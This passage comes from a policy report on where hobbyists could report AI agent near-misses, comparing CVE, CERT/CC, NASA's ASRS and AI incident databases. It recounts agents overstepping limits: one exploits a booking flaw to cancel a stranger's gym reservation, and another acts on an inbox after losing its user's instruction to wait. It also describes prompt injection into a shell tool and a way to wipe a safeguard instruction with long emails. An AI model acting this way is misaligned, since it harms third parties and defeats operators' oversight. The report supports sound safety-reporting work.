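As in the gym case, the model developer and OpenClaw could each reduce the risk, but here the operator could too, by withdrawing permission to send. CVE gives the first decision to the authority with the closest scope, and each party can reasonably say that the decision belongs to another.

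The operator might do better to report the framework's default setting. If OpenClaw let agents send email without confirmation by default and did not explain this clearly, an authority could treat the setting as a vulnerability. The record would then have a product, a version and an owner. If the documentation warned about the setting, or the operator had chosen it, the authority would probably not treat it as a vulnerability.

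### Whether model behaviour should get CVE numbers

Supporters of extending the system to AI can point to how shared names for flaws have helped in software. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack such identifiers. Zafran is a security vendor with a commercial interest, but the argument is plausible. Longpre and colleagues describe flaws that affect many companies' models at once, which the finder has to report to each company separately. A shared number would at least let the companies tell that they were discussing the same behaviour.

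The CVE rules are somewhat flexible about what counts as a vulnerability. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should normally agree. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The programme also accepts that changes in technology and attitudes can turn something once tolerated into a vulnerability, as happened with old encryption methods.

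The existing system can cover some prompt injection faults. GCVE's *CWE 1427* page treats prompt injection as a class of software weakness and includes a record for GitLab, a service for managing code, in which an attacker could use it to extract a private discussion. The record gives exact ranges of affected GitLab versions. The model was only part of the problem, and GitLab could repair its product.

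The case against extending the CVE system to agent behaviour is strongest when no attacker is involved. A record should help readers find out whether they are affected and what to install, and a record of an agent's bad decision often could do neither. The catalogue already has trouble identifying ordinary software, and its staff and volunteers are short of time. Thousands of entries about models that sometimes ignore instructions would make both problems worse. Readers might also assume a behaviour was gone because its record listed a "fixed" version.

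CVE should therefore give a behaviour a number when someone can trigger it repeatedly in a named product and the supplier can change that product to stop it. Other behaviours need a separate catalogue, which could link to CVE records where a software fault contributed.

### What a channel for amateurs can borrow

The permanent public identifier is the most useful part of the CVE system to copy. An operator could put it in an email to Anthropic, an issue on OpenClaw's repository and a warning to other users, and readers would know that all three referred to the same event or pattern. CVE authorities must also give the number to the person who reported the fault, so that person can follow what happens to the report.

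When a CVE authority merges two numbers for the same vulnerability, it rejects the redundant one. Little is lost, because the same repair fixes both. A new channel should also group duplicates under one public number, but it should keep and count each report, because a second report of an agent sending unapproved emails is evidence that the behaviour is not a freak event.

CVE's "disputed" tag would suit accounts like Bird's, which many readers doubted. A disputed record stays available with an explanation of the disagreement, which is fairer than deleting the account or presenting it as settled.

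CVE cannot let people learn from reports that stay confidential. A record can omit the finder's name, but the facts must become public, and a small detail such as the name of a gym may be enough to identify the people involved. CVE therefore does not suit an operator who wants to describe an embarrassing mistake privately so that others can avoid it, because the system rejects a number if the vulnerability it identifies stays secret. If every program worked as designed, there may also be no vulnerability to number.

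## CERTs and national cyber agencies

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability, but someone still has to find the vendor, get an answer and decide when to tell the public. A computer emergency response team (CERT) can do this when the person who found the vulnerability cannot. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has run since 1988. It takes reports from anyone about any vendor's product, so a hobbyist who finds a vulnerability in a booking service does not have to work out whose bounty rules apply.

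### How CERT/CC handles a report

CERT/CC recommends that finders also try to reach the vendor themselves. When someone asks for its help, CERT/CC follows roughly these steps:

1. The finder describes the vulnerability on a web form.
2. Analysts check the information and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because the fault is minor or because they lack the time.
3. They contact the vendor and pass on the finder's name, unless the finder has asked them not to.
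4. They set a date for publication, usually 45 days away.
5. If the vendor answers, they help to develop and test a repair and warn "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the faulty software. If the vendor does not answer, they send a reminder, try to alert the downstream vendors and publish anyway.
6. A week or two before the date, they send a draft of the public note to the vendor and the finder for comment.

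CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* starts the 45 days at the report, while its guide to the process starts them at the first attempt to contact the vendor. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The staff admit that 45 days can be "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". They defend having a deadline by arguing that, without responsible disclosure, finders often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

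The finder keeps more control than under Anthropic's bounty rules. CERT/CC has the final say over its own note, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time. The vendor has no veto, but if it disputes the assessment, CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement.

CERT/CC also corrects its mistakes publicly. It published a note about a Calix home router on 21 August 2026 and had replaced it with a retraction under the same number by mid-September, according to its list of notes. In October it retracted another note, apparently within two days of publishing it. If experienced analysts sometimes report faults that turn out not to exist, a channel for amateurs will too, and it will need a similar way to withdraw reports without deleting them.

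### Faults in AI software

Some of CERT/CC's notes concern software for building agents. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes how a small agent framework failed to properly filter text before passing it to a tool that runs commands. An attacker could plant commands in a chat message or in outside content, and the computer would run them. CERT/CC got no patch or statement from the vendor and published the note on 2 March. A hobbyist acting alone who got no reply could only have dropped the matter or posted the details.

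This was a kind of prompt injection, but CERT/CC could name the product and the missing filter. Other recent AI entries are similar. A July 2026 note in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists six vulnerabilities in SGLang, a program for serving models to many users. A September note covers a fault that could crash ExLlamaV3, which people use to run models on their own computers. In each case, a programmer can fix the problem by correcting ordinary code around the model.

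SEI set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), its purpose was to work out how to respond to AI incidents and to coordinate that response. SEI's director, Paul Nielsen, described the team's work as dealing with vulnerabilities that adversaries might exploit "against national assets", which is very different from the incident with Summer Yue's inbox.

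The team may now receive a wider mix of reports, because the FLARE-AI site from Longpre and colleagues can send them to CERT/CC. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes the site as a live demo. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says these reports arrive in VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

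Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, argues that a person who spots a problem in one model is not checking whether other vendors' products share it. A coordinator can check, so if an operator's agent misbehaved on Claude, someone might also look for the same behaviour in OpenAI's and Google's models. No single company's channel offers this. But FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, and the phrase "if warranted" allows CERT/CC to do nothing about those outside security.

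### Agencies that help victims

National cyber agencies protect government systems, warn the public and help the victims of attacks, though many also handle vulnerabilities. In the United States, CISA sponsors CERT/CC, which forwards reports about US government websites to CISA. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) recommends a web form for voluntary reports of cyber incidents or vulnerabilities, partly because it is encrypted. The playbook is for companies and agencies that exchange threat information with CISA, and it tells them to email their CISA representative after using the form. Hobbyists can also use the form, but they have no representative to email.

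In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice to everyone but concentrates its direct help on serious attacks against organisations. Individual victims of fraud or hacking in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report it to a national service run by the City of London Police. In Australia, individuals and businesses can report cybercrime through ReportCyber, an online service of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

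CERT/CC looks for faults that a vendor can repair, while a national agency's incident form is for someone under attack. An operator with a near-miss may have neither a repairable fault nor an attack to report. If an agent prepares to send a private document to the wrong person and the operator stops it in time, nobody has broken into anything and there is no victim. The operator may also be unable to say which product is at fault.

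### Warnings about OpenClaw

Several agencies have published advice on home-built agents. China's national response team warned on 10 March 2026 that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). Singapore's cyber agency, CSA, published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* on 28 May 2026.

Hong Kong's response team issued its own warning on 12 March, which did include a place to report. HKCERT (2026) described criminals who used fake GitHub pages and search results to spread malware to people looking for the OpenClaw installer. It told users to update the software and not to trust a skill because of its name or download count. If an agent asks its user to paste in a command, enter a system password or relax a security restriction, HKCERT says to treat this as a "high-risk event" and check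 the request before continuing.

HKCERT has an online form and a 24-hour hotline, both open to the public. It gives malware, phishing and denial-of-service attacks as examples of what to report. Someone who has installed a skill that steals passwords should call. A builder whose agent ignored an instruction could also try, but the staff would probably expect a report to involve an attacker.

ASD issued its notice of 11 August in response to the gym story. It classed the agent's behaviour as specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access. It also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other users.

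The first piece of advice would not have helped Andrew Bird, because booking a gym class is already a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The danger came from the flaw in the booking software, which he could not have known about when he chose the task. Approval before each action would have helped if the request showed whose reservation the agent was about to cancel.

ASD's notice does not tell operators where to report a similar event, and it does not mention ReportCyber. It refers readers to three guides, on adopting agents, on using AI in cyber defence and on defending against AI-enabled attacks, none of which is a guide to reporting. ASD asks readers only for feedback on the page. It cites the ABC's story as the basis for the notice, so it may well have learned about the gym from the news. Without a channel for near-misses, an agency that wants to warn people about agents has to rely on operators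 who are willing to talk to journalists.

### Which near-misses to send

A CERT is the right choice when an agent has exposed a security hole that affects many organisations or could soon hurt someone. Suppose an agent is booking a medical appointment and discovers that any patient can cancel any other patient's visit. The operator may not know which company makes the software or how many hospitals use it. Reporting the hole to CERT/CC will probably achieve more than emailing the hospital's general inbox, because CERT/CC can look for the vendor and follow up if nobody replies. Before it publishes, it may also warn organisations it considers critical to the country if it believes they are at risk.

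Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware than software security experts of coordinators such as CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Hobbyists are probably even less aware of them. Reporting also takes some effort, since CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields and CISA's has at least 18. CERT/CC allows anonymous reports, unlike CISA and most of the other systems in the survey.

The bigger obstacle is these organizations' remit. CERT/CC defines coordination as sharing information with the goal of producing a patch. Longpre and colleagues list CERT/CC's form as covering vulnerabilities and CISA's as covering security incidents. Yue's lost instruction fits neither category well, and CERT/CC would probably refer her to the OpenClaw project.

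CERT/CC might take the same flaw seriously if the report described it as an attack on a safeguard and included a demonstration. For example, an outsider might be able to remove Yue's instruction to wait by sending her agent enough long emails to make OpenClaw shorten the conversation. But few hobbyists would think of describing their own accident as an attack, and a reporting channel built for them should not depend on their doing so.

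### What a CERT would do with the gym case

The missing permission check is within CERT/CC's remit. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC published a note on several vulnerabilities in the web API of foreUP, a platform for managing golf courses, so it does cover leisure software. It might still decline to take a single fault of medium severity, especially since Bird's agent had already emailed the vendor. The case for involving CERT/CC would be stronger if the vendor ignored the email or other companies used the same code.

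The publication date would depend on when the event took place, and accounts conflict. The AI Incident Database gives 30 April. If Bird had reported it to CERT/CC that day, the 45 days would have ended on 14 June, eight weeks before the ABC's story. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, puts the event a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had compromised three organisations. Soon after the gym story broke, Information Age described that disclosure as no more than a fortnight old. That would place the event in late July and the end of the 45 days in September, so CERT/CC's note would have appeared after the ABC's story.

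Bird could have asked CERT/CC to withhold his name from the vendor. This would have protected him less than it would protect most finders, because his agent had apparently used the flaw, so the vendor's logs would probably show which member's account had sent the cancellation.

It is much less clear how a CERT would handle the agent's decision to try the command on a real person. If Bird had reported it through FLARE-AI, AISIRT's staff could have passed the report to Anthropic and OpenClaw and asked whether other models do the same, or they could have closed it because there was no attacker and no code to patch. Neither CERT/CC nor AISIRT has published a commitment to either course. An operator who wants Anthropic to know about such behaviour should therefore write to Anthropic as well.

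CERT/CC deals with vendors, so it probably wouldn't help the person who lost a place on the waitlist. An Australian could in principle report the interference to ReportCyber, but this person apparently never knew about the interference. Only the gym or its vendor could look up the cancelled reservation and restore it, so whoever reports the flaw to the vendor should include the time of the cancellation and ask for the place back.

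## Aviation's confidential reporting system

The US space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Unlike a CERT, which looks for a product to repair, ASRS also seeks reports of flights on which every machine worked but a person made a mistake. It keeps reporters' names secret and is open to private pilots and hobbyist drone pilots. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary systems run by an agency that is not a regulator.

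### Two flights into Dulles

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

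The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and enforces the rules of flying, started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Pilots were still wary of describing their errors to the agency that could punish them, as former ASRS director William Reynard recounts in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and had no power to discipline anyone, to take over the reports. NASA opened ASRS on 15 April 1976.

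The FAA still provides most of the money and grants the legal protection, while NASA handles the reporters' names. NASA bars ASRS analysts and managers from holding continuing jobs with the FAA, an airline or a similar organisation. Another former director, Connell, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) that legislation names NASA as the recipient of reports, not just "some 'third party'". That makes it harder for the FAA to move the work to a body that pilots trust less.

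### A report from a roof balcony

In October 2025 a hobbyist flew a DJI Mavic 3 drone from the roof balcony of an apartment building. The pilot's usual app for checking restrictions had shut down, so the pilot studied an aviation chart, which did not show a restricted area across the water. While the pilot filmed the city, the drone moved backwards over that area and a neighbouring prison. Three police officers came to the balcony that evening, compared flight tracks with the pilot and left without issuing a citation. The pilot's account is in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 recent reports involving drones.

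Drone flyers have their own form, which they can send online or by post. NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* describes the form's three parts. Reporters give their name, address and phone number on a strip at the top. The next part covers the weather, the location and the drone, and reporters may skip any question that doesn't apply. In the last part, they explain in their own words what happened, why they think it happened and how to prevent it.

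Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for crimes and accidents, which ASRS must pass on, and for hazards that someone needs to hear about quickly. They also combine reports about the same event. They give every report a rough category but choose only some for full analysis and the public database.

An analyst may then phone the reporter, as one did in the balcony case. Reynard explains that the ASRS mandate forbids analysts from phoning anyone else to check the story, and that the system could not afford investigations anyway.

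NASA next removes the strip with the reporter's details, stamps it with the date and mails it back as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and later destroys the original report, so a report that was confidential when filed becomes anonymous. NASA also makes the details of the event less specific. The balcony record gives only the month and a six-hour period, and replaces the name of the nearest airport with "ZZZ".

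An analyst also codes the report with standard labels so that researchers can find similar cases. The labels for the balcony flight include "Situational Awareness" and "Human-Machine Interface". After a final check, the record goes into the public database. This one was public by 9 January 2026, about three months after the flight.

If a report reveals a hazard that someone else could remove, ASRS can send that party an alert without the reporter's name. After one such alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. ASRS cannot order anyone to act, and it issues few alerts. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter *Callback*, lists 35 alerts for June 2026, when ASRS received 11,992 reports. The newsletter reaches many more people by printing excerpts from reports as lessons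 for other flyers, who read it more than 1.5 million times a year.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA now says it usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA gives its analysts' combined experience, over 600 years, but not their number. The 2023 total averages 408 reports per working day. If analysts read each report twice, at five minutes a reading, that would take 68 hours a day, or full-time work for more than eight people, before anyone calls the person who filed a report or codes a record.

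### What the FAA promises

In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA makes two promises. The first is not to use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, to punish anybody, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA may still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a police officer's record of a drone's flight.

The second promise covers cases where the FAA does have other evidence. It may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty, which is a fine, nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate, if:

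- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or an event that shows a lack of qualification or competence
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

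People can file as many reports as they like. But if the FAA records a violation and waives the penalty, the violation makes that person ineligible for another waiver for five years.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to be candid. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace may not know by the 10-day filing deadline whether the FAA noticed. Filing is free, and the stamped strip will protect the pilot if an enforcement letter arrives later. The deadline also gets the account to NASA while the pilot still remembers the flight. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer for the association's members recommends these reports "to anyone who will listen" because the waiver can keep a pilot flying.

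The "inadvertent" condition has proved hard to meet. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which a judge found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) upheld the decision, so the pilot could not rely on the waiver.

The exclusions probably helped the system survive. The FAA narrowed the original, more generous waiver in 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed a waiver at all. Reynard reports that people generally agreed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

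### Why the reports cannot be counted

ASRS reports cannot show how often something happens. NASA warns that several thousand reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude could represent more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near-collisions may seem to cluster in one region because pilots there know more about ASRS. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events, but even that calls for caution with drones, because some airline pilots in the set of 50 reported something that was only "possibly" a drone, and another thought the object might have been a kite.

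The waiver probably affects which events people report, because a hobbyist who has a close call without breaking a rule has less to gain from filing. Nine of the 50 reports came from recreational drone flyers, and all nine describe a drone that entered airspace without permission or flew, or may have flown, too high.

NASA argues that the reports are valuable mainly for their narratives, which explain why things went wrong. A few similar accounts can be enough to prompt a warning. ASRS issued an alert about crop-spraying drones after several pilots of crop-spraying planes reported near-collisions with them. The alert cites three reports, including one from a pilot whose plane touched the ground while avoiding a drone and flew on with corn stuck to the wing.

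Reynard adds that staff cannot tell which reports are trivial, because several minor ones may together point to a serious cause. This is a good reason for a channel for AI agents to keep even a report that an agent entered a dentist's appointment on the wrong date, though staff don't need to phone the operator about it.

### Private pilots

General aviation pilots sent 1,418 of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026 and 1,896 of the 11,992 in June, or 16% in both months. AOPA's *28th Nall Report* defines general aviation as everything except scheduled airlines and the armed services, so it includes police pilots, flight instructors and crop-dusters. People who fly for pleasure must therefore send a smaller share, but probably still thousands of reports a year.

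One of them flew alone up the Californian coast and tried at least four times to reach a controller by radio before entering the airspace around Monterey. No one answered, so the pilot descended to pass under the restricted layer. The pilot was reluctant to fly low over water without a life jacket, so turned to follow the shoreline and entered the core of the restricted area for about a minute. In the report, which NASA printed in August 2026, the pilot blames their own loss of awareness and their decision to fly under the airspace instead of over it. The pilot also blames poor radio reception along that coast, which they say has lasted for years, and proposes a new transmitter on a ridge.

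An operator's report about an agent could work the same way. Summer Yue, for example, could have admitted that she trusted a safeguard she had tested only on a small inbox, and pointed out that the software could discard her instruction without warning. A bug report to OpenClaw could cover the software problem, but her admission would be of little use there, even though other operators could learn from it immediately.

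### Drone hobbyists

People who fly drones for fun resemble the operators of home-built agents more closely. They buy a product with complicated software, often use it alone, and may know little about the rules of the airspace they enter. ASRS introduced a form for drone operators in 2021. By the end of June 2024, ASRS had received 692 reports involving drones, 340 of them from drone operators, according to director Becky Hooey's *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems*. Of the 265 operator reports that analysts had fully processed, 25% concerned recreational flying.

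If that share holds for all 340, ASRS received about 85 reports from recreational flyers in a little over three years, or roughly two a month. Unmanned Airspace puts recreational registrations with the FAA at 371,334 as of November 2025. At that rate, ASRS received about one report a year for every 14,000 registered flyers.

Even these reporters were mostly not beginners. Hooey found that 80% held the FAA certificate required for commercial drone work, although only 51% of the reports concerned commercial flights. The hobbyist on the balcony was also a qualified flight instructor with 2,500 flight hours, only 40 of them with drones. The pilot's report explains how the problem arose, how it came to light, what contributed to it and what the pilot would do differently. The pilot probably learned to write such reports through other aviation experience.

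The reports are useful despite their small number, because many describe a person who misunderstood what the software would do. One drone pilot exceeded the height limit because the controller showed metres and the rule was in feet. Another reporter warned that flyers assume DJI's software will keep them out of the airspace around major airports, even though it may let them take off there. Of the 275 drone operators who named one or more contributing factors, 161 chose equipment, control links or software, and 125 chose human factors.

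NASA invites drone flyers to report collisions and injuries but tells them not to report "accidents", a term with a legal definition in aviation. A hobbyist who injures someone may not know whether that legally counts as an accident, and therefore whether NASA will protect their name if they report it.

### CHIRP in the United Kingdom

The UK has had a similar programme, CHIRP, since 1982, which now publishes a separate newsletter about drones. In *Automated flight programmes need extra planning* (2026), CHIRP promises to protect reporters' identities and to delete their personal details once a report is complete. Reporting to CHIRP does not replace the reports that the law requires. In *Small Slips, Big Lessons*, CHIRP reminds private pilots to tell the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), about events that could have endangered an aircraft or other people.

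The drone newsletter covers ordinary mishaps. CAA's *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) lists a drone that crashed into thin branches, a collision with a drone while cycling, and a report titled "I forgot my Drone was in the sky". An earlier issue included a distracted pilot whose drone hit a child at an event, and CAA's *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025) recommends it to professionals and hobbyists. Just reading the titles makes it easier for readers to admit to equally embarrassing mistakes.

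CHIRP also publishes letters from readers who disagree with its articles. Dent, who manages the drone programme, printed one from a reader who had met an earlier article on temporary airspace restrictions with "incredulity and growing disbelief". Readers who have nothing to report can therefore still correct the people who interpret the reports.

CHIRP's drone programme appears to be even smaller than the American one. The latest report in its June 2026 issue is number 41, so the programme has probably received or published only about 40 since the numbering began. A channel for hobbyists' agents could therefore start with one or two knowledgeable people, though an easy form may not be enough to bring in many reports.

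### What does not carry over to AI agents

The FAA's offer to waive a suspension is valuable because the FAA is the body that pilots most fear. Nobody needs a licence to run OpenClaw, so no authority can make its operators the same offer. A model company could promise not to close the account of someone who reports a near-miss, but that would not help a person using a local model or stop the gym or its software vendor from taking action.

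A single regulator also makes it easier to act on the reports. The FAA writes the rules, oversees air traffic control and has offices that correct charts. For other hazards, an ASRS analyst can usually find the right airport or manufacturer. Reporting Andrew Bird's agent would have required separate messages to the booking software's vendor, Anthropic and OpenClaw, and none of the three can tell the others what to do.

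Pilots and analysts also have training in common. The Monterey pilot could write "Class C airspace" and "transponder" without explaining them, because the analysts are themselves pilots, controllers and mechanics. Different operators of AI agents, however, might describe a lost instruction as "it forgot", "it disobeyed me" or "the context was compacted", and somebody would have to recognise that these were the same problem.

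Aviation reports also usually come from the person who made the decision. Reynard argued for ASRS on the grounds that the best way to learn why people acted as they did is to ask them. Bird can explain why he asked for a better place on the waitlist, but not why the model tested a cancellation on a stranger. If he asks the model, it may produce a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause. A channel for agents therefore needs the trace as well as the narrative, and it may need to contact the operator again after someone has studied the trace. ASRS can no longer contact the reporter once it returns the strip.

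Copying the exclusion of crimes would be even riskier. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. That rarely matters to a pilot who misread a chart. But an agent that finds a way into someone else's system may have done something the law treats as unauthorised access, and these cases are among the most important to hear about. Bird might also fail the test of inadvertence, since he asked to move to the top of the list. The ASRS rules would therefore give the most protection to operators who report the least serious incidents.

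*ASRS*, a NASA paper, gives much of the credit for pilots' trust in the system to an advisory committee whose members promoted the programme in their unions and associations. Hobbyists who build agents have online forums but no comparable organisation. NASA also runs a version of ASRS for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined it, so having an independent operator with a good reputation was evidently not enough to persuade most of them. Hobbyists don't need an employer's permission to report, but a channel for them would still depend on companies to act on the reports.

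### Benefits that could replace the waiver

The lack of a licence would make a similar system unworkable only if people reported solely to avoid punishment. Reynard thought that a system like ASRS could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but he considered the ban on using reports against people essential. He described safety as a second motive, which lasts only if reporters can see that their reports produce results. In his time, NASA returned each report's identification strip with a letter of thanks, the latest newsletter and, where possible, a short personal note from the analyst. Reporters also told the staff that they learned a lot just by describing what had happened.

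The set of 50 drone reports partly supports him. Eighteen came from people in ordinary aircraft, nearly all of whom described a drone or unidentified object that came too close. They had apparently broken no rule, so a waiver was of little use to them, but most were airline crews or other professionals, for whom filing a report is part of the job. All nine recreational drone flyers had a possible violation to report.

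An AI channel should therefore offer hobbyists something they want soon after the event. The phone call may be the best part of ASRS to copy. Someone whose agent has just deleted files or contacted a stranger will probably want to know why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. An analyst who can read a trace could help with both, and would learn details that the operator didn't know to include in the report.

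## AI incident databases and the near-misses they lack

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect events that someone has already made public, whereas NASA receives private accounts of flights and publishes them without names. The databases' titles make them look like the obvious place to report. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has entries on both Summer Yue's inbox and Andrew Bird's gym.

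### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

By September 2026, the numbering on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1,697. The newest entries relied on sources such as a district attorney's press release, a broadcaster's report and local television news.

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, but the form begins with a field for the web address of a published source. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the next steps. The submitter enters the source's title, author, date and full text. Editors then check whether the event already has an incident number. If it doesn't, they write a neutral public description of about 500 characters and name the system, its developer, the "deployer" who used it, and whoever suffered or nearly suffered harm.

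An operator cannot submit an unpublished event. They could describe it on social media and submit the link, but editors prefer official documents first, then independent reporting, and first-hand posts last. Editors use a first-hand post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. For an agent run at home, the only corroboration may be the operator's own trace of the run.

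The database accepts near-misses under the name "near harm". The AI system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system must have prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

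By this test, Yue's run to the Mac mini was an outside intervention, so the email loss she prevented would count as a near harm. But suppose an agent tries to send a private document to a stranger, and the operator rejects the framework's approval request. Editors would probably leave the event out because the approval step is a built-in safeguard that worked. Other operators would still want to know about it, especially those who have turned approval off.

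The guide also normally excludes errors that occur only in testing. If Yue's agent had ignored her instruction on the test inbox, she would have found the flaw before it could do any damage, and it probably would not have qualified as an incident for the database.

Editors classify a weakness that has not yet led to a harmful or nearly harmful event as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports of issues that built up in the review queue during the database's first two years.

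### AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a public repository independent of government and industry. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which includes events that only "potentially" cause harm but requires that the event "becomes public", so a near-miss can qualify only if it is made public.

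AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires links to published coverage and the submitter's real name. AIAAIC promises to handle reports "in strict confidence", which may keep the submitter's name private, but the event itself is already public.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds its own entries in the news each day. A commercial service, Event Registry, scans more than 150,000 news articles and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. About 1,000 such events are sorted each day, and around 10 remain. Another model writes a public title and summary for each from up to three articles.

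The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm as well as for dangerous conditions, so near-misses qualify if a news outlet covers them. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit events directly. A 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues includes an OECD form, so direct submission may now be possible.

One collection could therefore class the same harmless event as a near harm, another as an incident and a third as a hazard. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that conflicting definitions make it harder to produce comparable research.

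### Two collections that take unpublished cases

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects cases from users and sorts them under security, ethics and performance, according to Longpre and colleagues. A case does not seem to need a press report, and it can become public. An agent that loses its instructions might fit under performance, but AVID, as its name suggests, is better suited to a weakness that other people can look for than to a one-time event.

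MITRE, which also administers the CVE system, comes closest to NASA's approach. Its site for reporting AI incidents opened in September 2024. The next month MITRE (2024) announced the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems. Anyone can submit an event, but MITRE shares anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors rather than with the public. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE body behind the project, compares the initiative to CVE and ASIAS, a programme for sharing aviation safety data.

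MITRE designed the exchange for organisations. According to IT Brew (2024), a company that submits an incident can join the group that sees the data. A hobbyist without an organisation would probably submit a report without ever seeing anyone else's. Other hobbyists would not see the report either. MITRE asks for "real-world" incidents and doesn't make clear whether near-misses count.

MITRE's publicly available knowledge base of attacks on AI is called ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. They also describe wider coverage of agents, but they focus on what an adversary could do with one. An operator whose agent went wrong on its own might get a report into MITRE's private collection, but the report would fit poorly in ATLAS.

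### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue devoted to agents, gives some idea of what the public record leaves out. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

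The curators admit a record only after they retrieve at least one supporting source and copy a sentence from it that establishes what happened. They keep other leads in quarantine, which held 52 leads when the study closed in September. They sort each record into one of four classes by how the event was discovered. They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence.

| Class | Records | With realised harm |
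|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack outside research | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no adversary triggered the event | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration: researchers showed what could go wrong | 86 | 3 |

### Only five failures without harm

Most near-misses a hobbyist might report would be classed as safety failures, but only five of the 92 safety-failure records describe an event that did no harm. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported events did no harm. At that ratio, the 87 harmful failures would come with about 400 harmless ones. Agents may not fail in the same proportions as hospitals, but the gap between five and 400 suggests that public sources miss most near-misses.

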